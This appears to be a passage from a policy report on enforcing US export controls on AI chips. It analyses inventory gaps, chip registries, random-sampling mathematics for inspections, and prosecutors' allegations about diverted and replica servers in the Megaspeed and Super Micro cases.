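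The officer can find the shortage only by putting the three lists together. If a different officer covers each country, or the visits are a year apart, no one may ever do that. BIS would also have trouble finding the shortage from its export records. Suppose all the sales took place before November 2026 and needed no license. Only the 100 servers for Malaysia left from an American port, so BIS has export filings for 100. If it added up all three visits, it would find 210, more than twice what it expected, and have no reason to think any were missing.

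If officers visit the sites on different dates, the company could also get some servers counted twice by moving them from one site to the next between inspections. To rule this out, the officers have to visit all the sites on the same day or record serial numbers and compare them afterwards.

### A property company as the buyer

The cloud company in this example has sites to visit, but some buyers resell everything and have none. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people in connection with Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarizes the indictment, which contains allegations rather than findings by a court.

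Two of the defendants owned and controlled Janford, which never took part in a property deal despite its name. Prosecutors allege that the group used it as a front to buy GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand without a license. A third defendant allegedly supplied GPUs through an electronics company in Alabama. The group allegedly used false paperwork and fake contracts, and received more than $3.89 million from China.

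The indictment describes four exports. The first two sent 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 GPUs and 50 separate H200 GPUs.

When an Alabama company sold GPUs to a Florida property company, the GPUs had not yet been exported. The seller's books showed a domestic sale, and there was no foreign site for an export control officer to visit. The buyer would make the export filing later, if at all. The best chance to catch a plan to export the GPUs illegally was at the sale, when a property company's interest in data center GPUs should have raised questions. BIS guidance tells sellers to check that an order fits the customer's line of business, but this check doesn't help if the seller is part of the plan.

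A front company can also deceive an honest supplier. A man named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global, according to the plea agreement that The Wire China describes. Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

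### The Megaspeed gap

Megaspeed's case involves far more chips and is unresolved. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centers and rents them to customers including China's Alibaba. It began in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in the region.

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware with Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites. From its founding to November 2025, Megaspeed imported hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs and worth at least $4.6 billion. Thairath Online traces the import figure to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. Nvidia audited the sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, enough to fill about 6,250 eight-GPU servers.

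The balance calculation covers only the chips received and treats resales, returns and scrap as zero, because nobody has published figures for them. It also depends on how many GPUs each imported product contained and how many of the servers had reached a data center by the time of the audit. Servers still in boxes would count as imported but not as found.

Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of diversion. According to Grunewald, it later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had "counted every one". Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling.

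If Nvidia is right, the gap shows only that an audit of data centers misses chips in storage. But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the warehouses, and 50,000 would be a lot for a rental company to leave idle. Of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited, two said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Those two may have known the tenant by another name, since Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary is called Speedmatrix. Nvidia could largely resolve the question by publishing the number of chips at each site on a single date, or by giving BIS the serial numbers to compare with the server builders' shipping records.

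Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, handles this uncertainty reasonably. It lists the 50,000 chips as allegedly diverted or missing, but its model includes the possibility that none reached China.

American officials had visited Megaspeed before the audit. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The statement doesn't mention a count of chips. The presence of Singaporean police suggests that the check took place at the company's office in Singapore, but most of the chips were in other countries.

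Also in June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Stanciuc reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the firm off. Sales through other companies may explain this. Epoch AI notes reporting that Megaspeed bought from a server builder, Aivres, as well as from Nvidia. If other companies did supply the chips, an officer who relied on Nvidia's sales records would have underestimated what Megaspeed received.

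On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. It added that officials' visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were regular monitoring and didn't clear the company.

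On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to the filing quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The quoted wording is not a finding that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

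Megaspeed has been losing its data centers. Bridge Data Centers ended its contract at a Malaysian site and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Another operator, DayOne, cut ties with Speedmatrix after the Entity List announcement, as Malaysiakini reported in *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A tenant that loses its space has to move, store or sell its servers. Unless someone records where they go, the next inspector will have even fewer records to compare a count with.

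### Broken chips and honest discrepancies

Broken chips can explain a small gap, but not one of 37%. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research center. Its staff replaced roughly five of them a year (about 0.45%) because of hardware and memory failures.

At that rate, the Malaysian data center with 800 GPUs would replace three or four a year. Each replacement leaves the total the same but changes a serial number. If the operator doesn't update its list, an officer will find a module that isn't on the list and won't find one that is. Assuming failures are independent, a site of this size has about a 3% chance of going a year without a replacement. An officer who treated every mismatch as a violation would therefore accuse almost every honest operator of this size that didn't update its list.

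Repairs can also change the total temporarily. An operator may remove a faulty module weeks before its replacement arrives, or keep a few uncounted spares on a shelf.

The officer can also use the rate to test an operator's claims. At that rate, the company that received 1,000 chips and says it returned 40 in two years would have expected about nine failures. The difference gives the officer good reason to ask the manufacturer whether it got all 40 back, but it doesn't prove fraud. The rate comes from one fairly small group of GPUs at one research center, and a commercial site might run its chips harder or receive a bad batch.

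BIS would be unwise to write off a fixed percentage of chips as failed without proof. At the measured failure rate, a company with 100,000 GPUs could report 450 failures a year without attracting suspicion. At $50,000 each, those chips would be worth $22.5 million. A manufacturer's receipt listing the chips' serial numbers would make a false claim much harder.

### What a chip registry would fix

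The most direct remedy for scattered records is a chip registry, a central record of each controlled chip's serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run one, which would let it cross-check reports from different companies and look for patterns of diversion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls more generally for governments to monitor shipments and track chip inventories.

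In the invented example, a registry would expose the 30 missing servers. When the Malaysian site reported sending 10 servers to Thailand, the Thai site would have to confirm that they had arrived. If it didn't, BIS would know which 10 to ask about. If it confirmed falsely, its declared inventory would rise to 90, and an officer who counted 80 would see the shortage. A registry would also flag a serial number that two sites claimed at once.

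Registries would also help investigators trace a system after it is found. Gigabyte traced a system of 72 Blackwell GPUs in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). A manufacturer's records can already identify the first buyer, but they may not include later buyers. With a registry, BIS could look up the last registered owner and ask that company where the system was supposed to be.

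For this to work, the registry has to list GPU modules as well as servers, and link each module to its server. Otherwise an operator could remove the modules and leave the registered server cases in place. The registry also has to cover resales between foreign companies and servers built outside the United States. Avellar and Grunewald warn that this requires help from re-exporters and foreign governments, and that such help may not be available everywhere.

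BIS would need staff to maintain the registry and act on the mismatches it flags, and BIS already struggles to follow up on its own checks. If ordinary repairs produced thousands of mismatches, staff could miss the few that mattered.

A registry also can't show whether its entries are true, so BIS would still have to send someone to check. A company can divert a chip and leave it registered at the old address, record a sale to a shell company that closes a month later, or put a registered chip's label on something else.

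Chips sold before the registry opened would be especially hard to cover. BIS could require owners to register the chips they already have, but a company that had diverted 30 servers would register only the chips it had kept. Its inventory would look complete unless BIS compared its registration with years of sellers' records.

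## Sampling and the detection of partial diversion

Even if BIS has a complete and honest list of what a site should hold, an officer can rarely check every item. Counting server cases is quick, but reading a module's serial number or testing whether a machine works takes minutes each time, and some sites hold thousands of servers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips.

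How well sampling detects diversion depends mostly on how many servers are missing. If a company has sold every server, the first check will expose it. Partial diversion is harder to detect because the company keeps some of the servers at the declared site, and most of those an officer asks to see will be there.

### The chance of finding a missing server

Suppose two of the ten servers on a list are missing, and an officer picks three from the list at random and asks to see them. The chance that the first is there is 8/10. If it is, seven of the other nine are there too, so the chance for the second is 7/9. If the second is also there, the chance for the third is 6/8. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance that all three are there. The detection probability, which is the chance that the officer finds at least one server missing, is therefore 53%.

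For a list of N servers with D gone and n checks, the detection probability is:

*P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)*

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only servers that are present. This is the hypergeometric formula, and it is exact if the officer chooses at random and never checks the same server twice.

When the list is much longer than the sample, each check has nearly the same chance of finding a missing server. That chance is the missing share, f = D/N, and the formula becomes simpler:

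*P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n*

For a 95% detection probability, (1 − f)^n has to be 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). Rounded up, this gives:

| Missing share | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of random checks the officer needs for a 95% chance of finding a gap is about three divided by the missing share. The size of the list hardly matters once it is long, so 299 checks can find a 1% gap among 100,000 servers or a million.

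At smaller sites, the exact formula requires somewhat smaller samples. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for plant health inspectors, uses the exact (hypergeometric) formula for small lots of cargo and approximations for large ones.

The table below applies the exact formula to a site with 2,107 servers, the number that Super Micro's compliance staff recorded at a buyer in Southeast Asia in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The times assume ten minutes per server. That is the longest that *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expects staff to need for one chip mailed in by its owner.

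| Servers missing | Checks for 95% detection | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 105 (5%) | 58 | 10 hours |
| 21 (1%) | 279 | 47 hours |
| 1 | 2,002 | 334 hours |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing server, the officer has to check 95% of the list, which would take one person more than eight working weeks.

Even if one of BIS's sentinel teams spent its whole hour and a half per visit on servers, it could check only nine. If 5% of the servers were missing, the team would have a 37% chance of detecting it.

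### Why the sample has to be random and late

To find missing servers, the officer has to choose serial numbers from the list and ask the company to produce those servers. An officer who walks down the aisle and picks servers at random can find replicas or servers that are not on the list, but will never pick a missing one.

The formulas also assume that the company can't predict which servers the officer will choose. If the officer always checks the 58 servers nearest the door, the company can keep 58 real ones there and sell the other 2,049. The officer would check as many servers as in the table but have no chance of detecting the sale.

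Random selection prevents this only if the company learns the choice too late to react. BIS usually has to announce a visit, but not the sample. An officer can copy the list on arrival, so that the company can't change it afterwards, and then choose the servers with random numbers. A company that has rented out or sold some of its servers might be able to bring them back within two weeks, but not within ten minutes.

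The officer also must not accept substitutes. Suppose the company says one of the chosen servers is away for repair and offers the one next to it. If the officer accepts such swaps, the sample will include only servers the company can show, and the probability of detecting diversion will fall to zero. The officer should record the server as missing until the company proves where it is.

An officer who notices something odd, such as a rack that gives off no heat, should inspect it in addition to making the random checks. These extra checks can only help, but the percentages in the tables apply just to the random ones.

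### When a false server looks real

So far, an officer who asks for a missing server always discovers that it is missing. A company can prevent this by showing something else in its place, such as a replica with a copied label. Let d be the chance that the officer recognizes a false item when examining it. Each check now succeeds with probability fd instead of f:

*P ≈ 1 − (1 − fd)^n*

If a tenth of the servers are false, the results are:

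| Chance of recognizing a false server (d) | Detection with 29 checks | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 29 |
| 50% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 25% | 299 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

In the last row, fd is zero, so P is zero for any n. Even if the officer examines all 2,107 servers, they will report that nothing is wrong.

The formula overstates what inspection can achieve in two situations. One is a site with few false servers and a low d, where the officer runs out of servers before reaching the number of checks the formula calls for. An officer who examines every server at a site with D false ones has a detection probability of 1 − (1 − d)^D. With 21 false servers and a d of 10%, this is 89%, so even a complete inspection falls short of 95%.

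The other situation is more serious. The formula assumes that checks are independent, but a company will probably make all its replicas the same way, so an officer who misses the flaw in one is likely to miss it in the rest. Suppose half of all officers know what to look for and half don't. The average d is then 50%, and the table gives a 95% chance of detection after 59 checks. But the probability that an officer detects the replicas can't exceed 50%, however many checks the officer makes, because half of all officers would be fooled by every replica.

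Examining a few servers thoroughly can therefore be better than reading many labels. If a tenth of the servers are fake, an officer who reads 100 labels and has a 5% chance of spotting each fake will find at least one 39% of the time. An officer who tests only ten servers, but has a 90% chance of spotting each fake, will do so 61% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and then confirm some chips by attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

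### Missing servers and missing GPUs

Nuclear inspectors have worked with these problems for decades. Under nonproliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then regularly verify those declarations on site (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

The inspectors look for three sizes of discrepancy, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. They count items such as fuel assemblies to find gross defects, meaning missing items. To find partial defects, where some of the material in an item is gone, they weigh items or measure their radiation, with an uncertainty of 1 to 10%. To find bias defects, which are very small shortfalls, they analyze samples with an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1%.

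AI servers have gross and partial defects too. Suppose the Malaysian data center, with 100 servers and 800 GPUs, wants to divert 80 of the GPUs. It can do this in several ways:

- It can remove ten whole servers. An officer who counts the cases will find 90 instead of 100.
- It can take one GPU from each of 80 servers. The count of cases is now correct, but four out of five servers are one GPU short. An officer who opens two at random and counts the modules has a 96% chance of finding a gap.
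- It can empty ten servers and leave the cases in the racks. The count is again correct, and 90 servers are complete. The officer now has to open 25 servers for a 95% chance of finding an empty one.

A company that is diverting chips and knows how inspections work will take all the chips from a few servers, so an officer who plans for the average theft, or for one spread evenly over the site, will open too few servers to detect it reliably.

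Opening 25 servers also disrupts the operator's work, because each server has to be shut down while someone slides out the tray. Software can list the modules without interrupting anything, but the operator controls the software. A reasonable compromise is to count all the cases, have the software list the modules in a larger random sample, and open a few servers from that sample to check the software's list.

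### The 130 servers in Taiwan

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case of partial diversion. Eight, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two at Super Micro's, are charged over the illegal export of AI servers. The ninth is charged over money allegedly taken from a distributor. The following account comes from the prosecutors, and no court has ruled on it.

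Flying Tiger Technology ordered 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. False end-user documents stated that all of them would be installed at one rented facility in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The company received them in lots of 2, 64 and 64, as Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports. Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 on their way to Japan.

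Suppose those 56 had been at the declared facility when an officer arrived with the list of 130. The chance that four servers chosen at random would all be there is:

*(56/130) × (55/129) × (54/128) × (53/127) ≈ 3%*

Because more than half the servers were gone, four checks would have found at least one missing server about 97% of the time, provided that the officer could recognize a fake server.

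If the group had sold four servers instead of 74, the same four checks would have found a gap only 12% of the time. The officer would have needed 68 checks, more than half the list, for a 95% chance of finding one.

An officer might have detected the diversion without sampling. The data center didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers, and prosecutors say the defendants knew this. The 56 servers that customs seized were also about to leave, so an officer who visited at the right time might have found an empty room. After the second lot had gone to China, every server delivered up to then was missing, and a single check would have revealed the diversion.

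The sale included an inspection, but only before delivery. Nvidia and Super Micro require their staff to visit the site for orders of more than eight servers. Prosecutors say that the Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee staged this visit by taking "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data center, concealing that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space there, and reporting the inspection as complete (TNW, 2026). Sampling formulas don't account for an inspector who is part of the scheme. A short visit after delivery by someone who didn't work for the sellers would have been more useful than any improvement to the earlier check.

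### Sampling the world's chips

An officer can find a gap only at a site they visit. If BIS has a 50% chance of visiting a site this year and the officer has a 95% chance of finding a gap there, the overall chance of finding it is about 48%. More checks during the visit can raise this to 50% at most.

CNAS avoids having to choose sites by sampling from a single list of all exported chips. In its 2023 proposal, BIS would keep a chip registry and pick random serial numbers from it every two weeks, and the owners would have to submit those chips for inspection at short notice. Using the approximate formula above, CNAS calculates that if smugglers have taken 10,000 of one million chips, or 1%, BIS would need 229 inspections to detect the loss with 90% confidence. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, which CNAS rounds to one chip in every 2,000. If the stock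 grew to ten million, detecting a loss of 10,000 would take about 5,000 inspections a year.

These samples are small for such a large stock because they are meant to detect only very large-scale smuggling. If smugglers had taken 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the 229 inspections would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them.

CNAS chose 10,000 because a laboratory needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips to develop a leading AI model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a data center for training the most advanced models needs so many chips.

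The argument is sound for detecting large-scale smuggling but weaker for stopping it. Suppose 50 unconnected smugglers have each taken 200 chips. The total is still 10,000, so the sample still has a 90% chance of including a missing chip. But investigators who trace that chip find one smuggler with 200 chips, and the other 49 carry on. The shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were small ones of this kind.

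The calculation also treats all chips as equally risky. CNAS points out that BIS could inspect chips at trusted cloud companies much less often and spend the time on riskier buyers. It also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remain a small part of the market. Smugglers could exploit such an exemption by placing many small orders, so BIS would have to watch for growth in small purchases as a share of the market.

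### How many site visits a million chips need

Grunewald estimates that 70 data center visits a month for every million chips would give auditors a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. At each visit, an auditor would check that the site had the expected number of servers and pick a few at random for closer inspection. The estimate assumes that auditors visit sites with more chips more often.

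The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or roughly $3,000 each. That estimate is realistic if the auditor lives nearby, but less so if the auditor has to fly in. Grunewald nevertheless considers the total an upper bound, because private auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. Even if the visits cost several times as much, the total would be a tiny fraction of the price of the chips.

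The number of visits would be the harder problem for BIS. Checking a million chips would take 840 visits a year, more than half of BIS's current total for all controlled goods. Checking ten million chips at sites of the same size would take 8,400, more than five times that total.

The 95% figure is plausible for the theft of whole servers, because the auditor counts all of them. It can't apply to every kind of theft. If someone removes one GPU from a site with thousands and leaves the server case in place, an auditor who opens a few servers will almost certainly miss the theft.

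### Why small sites cost more

The number of visits needed depends on how many sites hold the chips. If visits come at random times, a site that averages three visits per half-year has about a 95% chance of at least one in that period (1 − e^−3). BIS could instead visit every site exactly once per half-year, with a third of the trips, but a company would then know after each visit that no other would come until the next half-year.

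The table shows 800,000 chips in 100,000 eight-GPU servers, divided among sites in three ways. The last column gives the number of servers an officer must check at each visit for a 95% chance of finding a 1% gap.

| Sites | Servers per site | Visits in six months | Checks per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 30 | 294 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 258 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 95 |

With a thousand small sites, BIS needs a hundred times as many visits as with ten large ones. Each visit takes about a third as many checks, so the total rises from about 8,800 servers in the first row to 285,000 in the last. A small site needs so many checks for its size because 1% of it is a single server, and officers have to check nearly every server to find one that is missing.

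Grunewald's rate comes to 336 visits in six months for 800,000 chips, which is close to the middle row. BIS would need far fewer visits than Grunewald estimates if most chips are in a few very large data centers, and more if they are scattered among small resellers and rental companies.

It makes sense to visit large sites more often, but smugglers can respond by diverting chips from small ones. Grunewald's 95% is the detection probability for a randomly chosen chip, and smugglers don't choose at random. Suppose 90% of chips are at large sites with a detection probability of 99%, and the other 10% are at small sites with a detection probability of 59%. The average is 95%, but smugglers will choose the small sites, where it is 59%. BIS should therefore look at the detection probability for the sites it covers worst as well as the average. The IAEA's statistical manual for nuclear inspectors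 includes results from game theory, the mathematics of choosing a strategy against an opponent who is also choosing one.

A smuggler who wants many chips has to divert them from several small sites, which raises the risk of being caught. If the smuggler uses five of these sites, the chance that none is caught is only about 1% (0.41 to the fifth power). This helps BIS only if investigators can link the five sites. If each belongs to a different shell company, the smuggler can abandon any site that is caught and keep using the rest.

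### Steady small losses

A company can also spread a diversion over time. Suppose an officer visits the site with 2,107 servers every six months and checks 58 at random, which gives a 95% chance of detecting a gap of 105 servers. The company instead removes ten servers before each visit. Afterwards it writes them off as broken and buys ten replacements, which returns the list to 2,107. In five years it diverts 100 servers. TNW reports that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, so the company could take in about $10 million every six months.

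At each visit, the officer has a 24% chance of choosing at least one of the ten missing servers. Over ten visits, the chance of doing so at least once rises to 94%, nearly the same as for the single large theft. In theory, then, the company can delay detection but barely reduce its overall chance of being caught. It has about an even chance of getting through the first two or three visits, by which point it has sold 20 or 30 servers.

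In practice the company's chances are much better, because officers have to allow for honest mistakes. Repairs change serial numbers, and lists go out of date. Suppose the officer accepts one mismatch per visit as an ordinary error and reports a problem only when there are two or more:

| | Any mismatch counts | One mismatch allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 105 servers gone, one visit | 95% | 80% |
| Ten servers gone, one visit | 24% | 3% |
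| Ten servers gone before each of ten visits | 94% | 26% |

Allowing one mismatch only slightly reduces the officer's chance of finding the large theft, but it cuts the chance of detecting the steady small losses over five years from 94% to 26%.

Nuclear inspectors choose their detection goals in advance. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numbers to the IAEA in 1977 for four goals: the amount of material that matters, the time within which inspectors should notice its loss, the probability that they will, and the probability of a false alarm. The IAEA accepted the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. For chips, CNAS's plan sets the first three at 10,000 chips, six months and 90%. BIS would also need to set the fourth by deciding how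 many honest companies it is willing to investigate by mistake, since that determines how many mismatches an officer can ignore.

BIS can also make slow theft harder by keeping missing servers on the list until the company proves what happened to them. In the example, the list would include 10 missing servers at the first visit, 20 at the second and 30 at the third. If any mismatch counted, the officer would have a 94% chance of finding one by the fourth visit, after two years instead of five.

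If the company writes the servers off before each visit, no sample from the current list can include them, so the officer has to examine the write-offs. IAEA inspectors check individual items and also test the overall balance of material. The chip company's balance over several years would look odd because it writes off 20 servers a year, containing 160 GPUs. At the failure rate that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications measured, a site with 16,856 GPUs would replace about 76 a year, and it would normally replace single modules and keep the servers.

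## Replica servers, swapped labels and concealed chips

A random sample is only useful if the officer can tell a real server from a fake one. The most detailed public account of an attempt to prevent that comes from a federal case in New York concerning the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors say that a group including one of the company's founders sent real servers to China and showed inspectors replicas.

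### The Super Micro case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the indictment, which a court unsealed in March 2026. The indictment refers to the company only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that the three people charged were associated with it. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The events described below are prosecutors' allegations.

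The group worked through a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment. Company-1 ordered servers from Super Micro and claimed to be the end user, while brokers dealt with the real customers in China. In 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

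Servers worth at least $510 million reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. At $50,000 per chip, that is about 10,000 GPUs. CNAS designed its sampling plan to detect a loss of that size within six months.

Super Micro's compliance staff began an audit of these sales in late 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and put holds on shipments as Company-1's orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an account based on the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped Company-1's executives control access during audits, and helped produce false leases for data center space.

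The leases mattered because 2,000 eight-GPU servers draw about 20 megawatts, and a buyer with nowhere to run them has no obvious reason to order them for its own use. An auditor could have checked the leases by calling the landlord or asking for electricity bills.

In another audit, in August 2025, Super Micro's staff recorded the 2,107 servers used in the sampling examples. Prosecutors say the group had staged thousands of dummy servers, which are non-working replicas, for the company's inspectors, and the real ones had already gone to China. Most or all of the 2,107 were therefore probably replicas.

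Even if all 2,107 servers had been real, at $400,000 each they would have been worth about $840 million, only a third of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Unless the company bought most of the rest after August, the auditors should also have been looking for thousands of other servers.

The Commerce Department visited in December 2025 for a post-shipment verification. Beforehand, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same replicas at a warehouse Company-1 had rented. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, then packing the replicas in Super Micro's boxes.

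AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. An officer may mistake such a person for an independent witness. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials before a visit so that inspectors can check them at the door. In this case the officer could also have called the law firm.

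### What the defendants admit and deny

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and a count of obstruction. By pleading guilty, Sun admitted those crimes, but not necessarily every detail in the indictment. The details of the replicas and the hair dryer are still the prosecutors' account, though they have published photographs of the dummy servers and stills from the warehouse cameras. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

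Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The trial was due in November 2026, but Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it was postponed to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. Chang has not appeared in court.

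The March date may move too, because prosecutors have since added a defendant. On 8 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao and said the conspiracy had acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers and coordinated shipments to China. *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the buyers included a technology conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

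This accusation is more direct than the "significant risk" of diversion that BIS cited when it moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. But it doesn't explain the 50,000-GPU gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's audit, because Company-1 was the official buyer of the servers in this case.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, that it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, and that Megaspeed was never its customer. It also says an outside investigation found no sales of controlled products to known restricted parties. That finding is compatible with the charges, because if Company-1 hid the real customers, Super Micro would have recorded sales to an apparently acceptable buyer in Southeast Asia.

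### Whether the Commerce officer was deceived

The U.S. Department of Justice describes the replicas as part of "an attempt to pass" the December inspection, which leaves open whether the attempt worked. But *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that prosecutors described repeated deceptions of both the company's compliance staff and the export control authorities.

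Prosecutors allege that the group lied to the officer, but they have not announced whether the officer believed the lie or what rating BIS gave the check. Sun's plea doesn't establish that the officer was fooled, because conspiring to deceive an officer is a crime even if the deception fails. A grand jury returned the indictment about three months after the visit, so the officer may have noticed something wrong, or investigators may already have been watching the group. The case therefore doesn't prove that replicas got past a BIS inspection.

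The evidence that the replicas got past the company's audit is stronger. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Rybicki, an outside commentator, as saying that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. But if the group did arrange for a friendly auditor, the replicas may not have had to fool anyone.

In either case, the auditors counted many servers in August while the real ones were in China. The people who allegedly sent the servers away also controlled what the auditors saw and which numbers were on it. Comparing stickers with a list shows only that someone put the right stickers on. To learn more, an officer has to examine something that the company can't easily copy.

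### Six levels of examination

The table lists six ways to examine an eight-GPU server. The later ones generally give an officer a better chance of recognizing a false server (the *d* of the sampling formulas) but need more cooperation from the operator. The times are rough estimates and assume that a technician helps.

| Examination | What it can prove | Time per server | Access needed | What can defeat it |
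|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes | The number of boxes | Seconds | Entry to the building | Empty boxes, replicas, borrowed servers |
| Reading labels | The labels match the list | A minute, or more if boxed | Entry, and help with unpacking | Copied or moved labels |
| Opening the case | Modules of the right appearance are inside | 10 to 20 minutes | A shutdown, if the server is running | Imitation or broken modules |
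| Powering on | The server works | About 10 minutes if installed, hours if not | Electricity and cooling | A working server with missing or cheaper GPUs |
| Reading the identity in software | The model and serial number that each GPU reports | A minute once running | An administrator's login | Altered software |
| Attestation | A particular genuine GPU has answered | A few minutes once running | A login and the manufacturer's records | A reply from a chip elsewhere, or a stolen key |

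In the December inspection, the replicas were in the manufacturer's own boxes, so the officer could have counted perfectly and still found nothing wrong.

Reading labels catches a company that shows inspectors other servers of the same model without changing the numbers on their labels. At a minute each, reading the labels on 2,107 servers would take 35 hours, and servers in boxes would take longer because each weighs over 100 kilograms. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also look for signs of tampering on the stickers, which might have helped in this case. But a skilled forger can print new labels instead of moving old ones, which may leave no damage to find.

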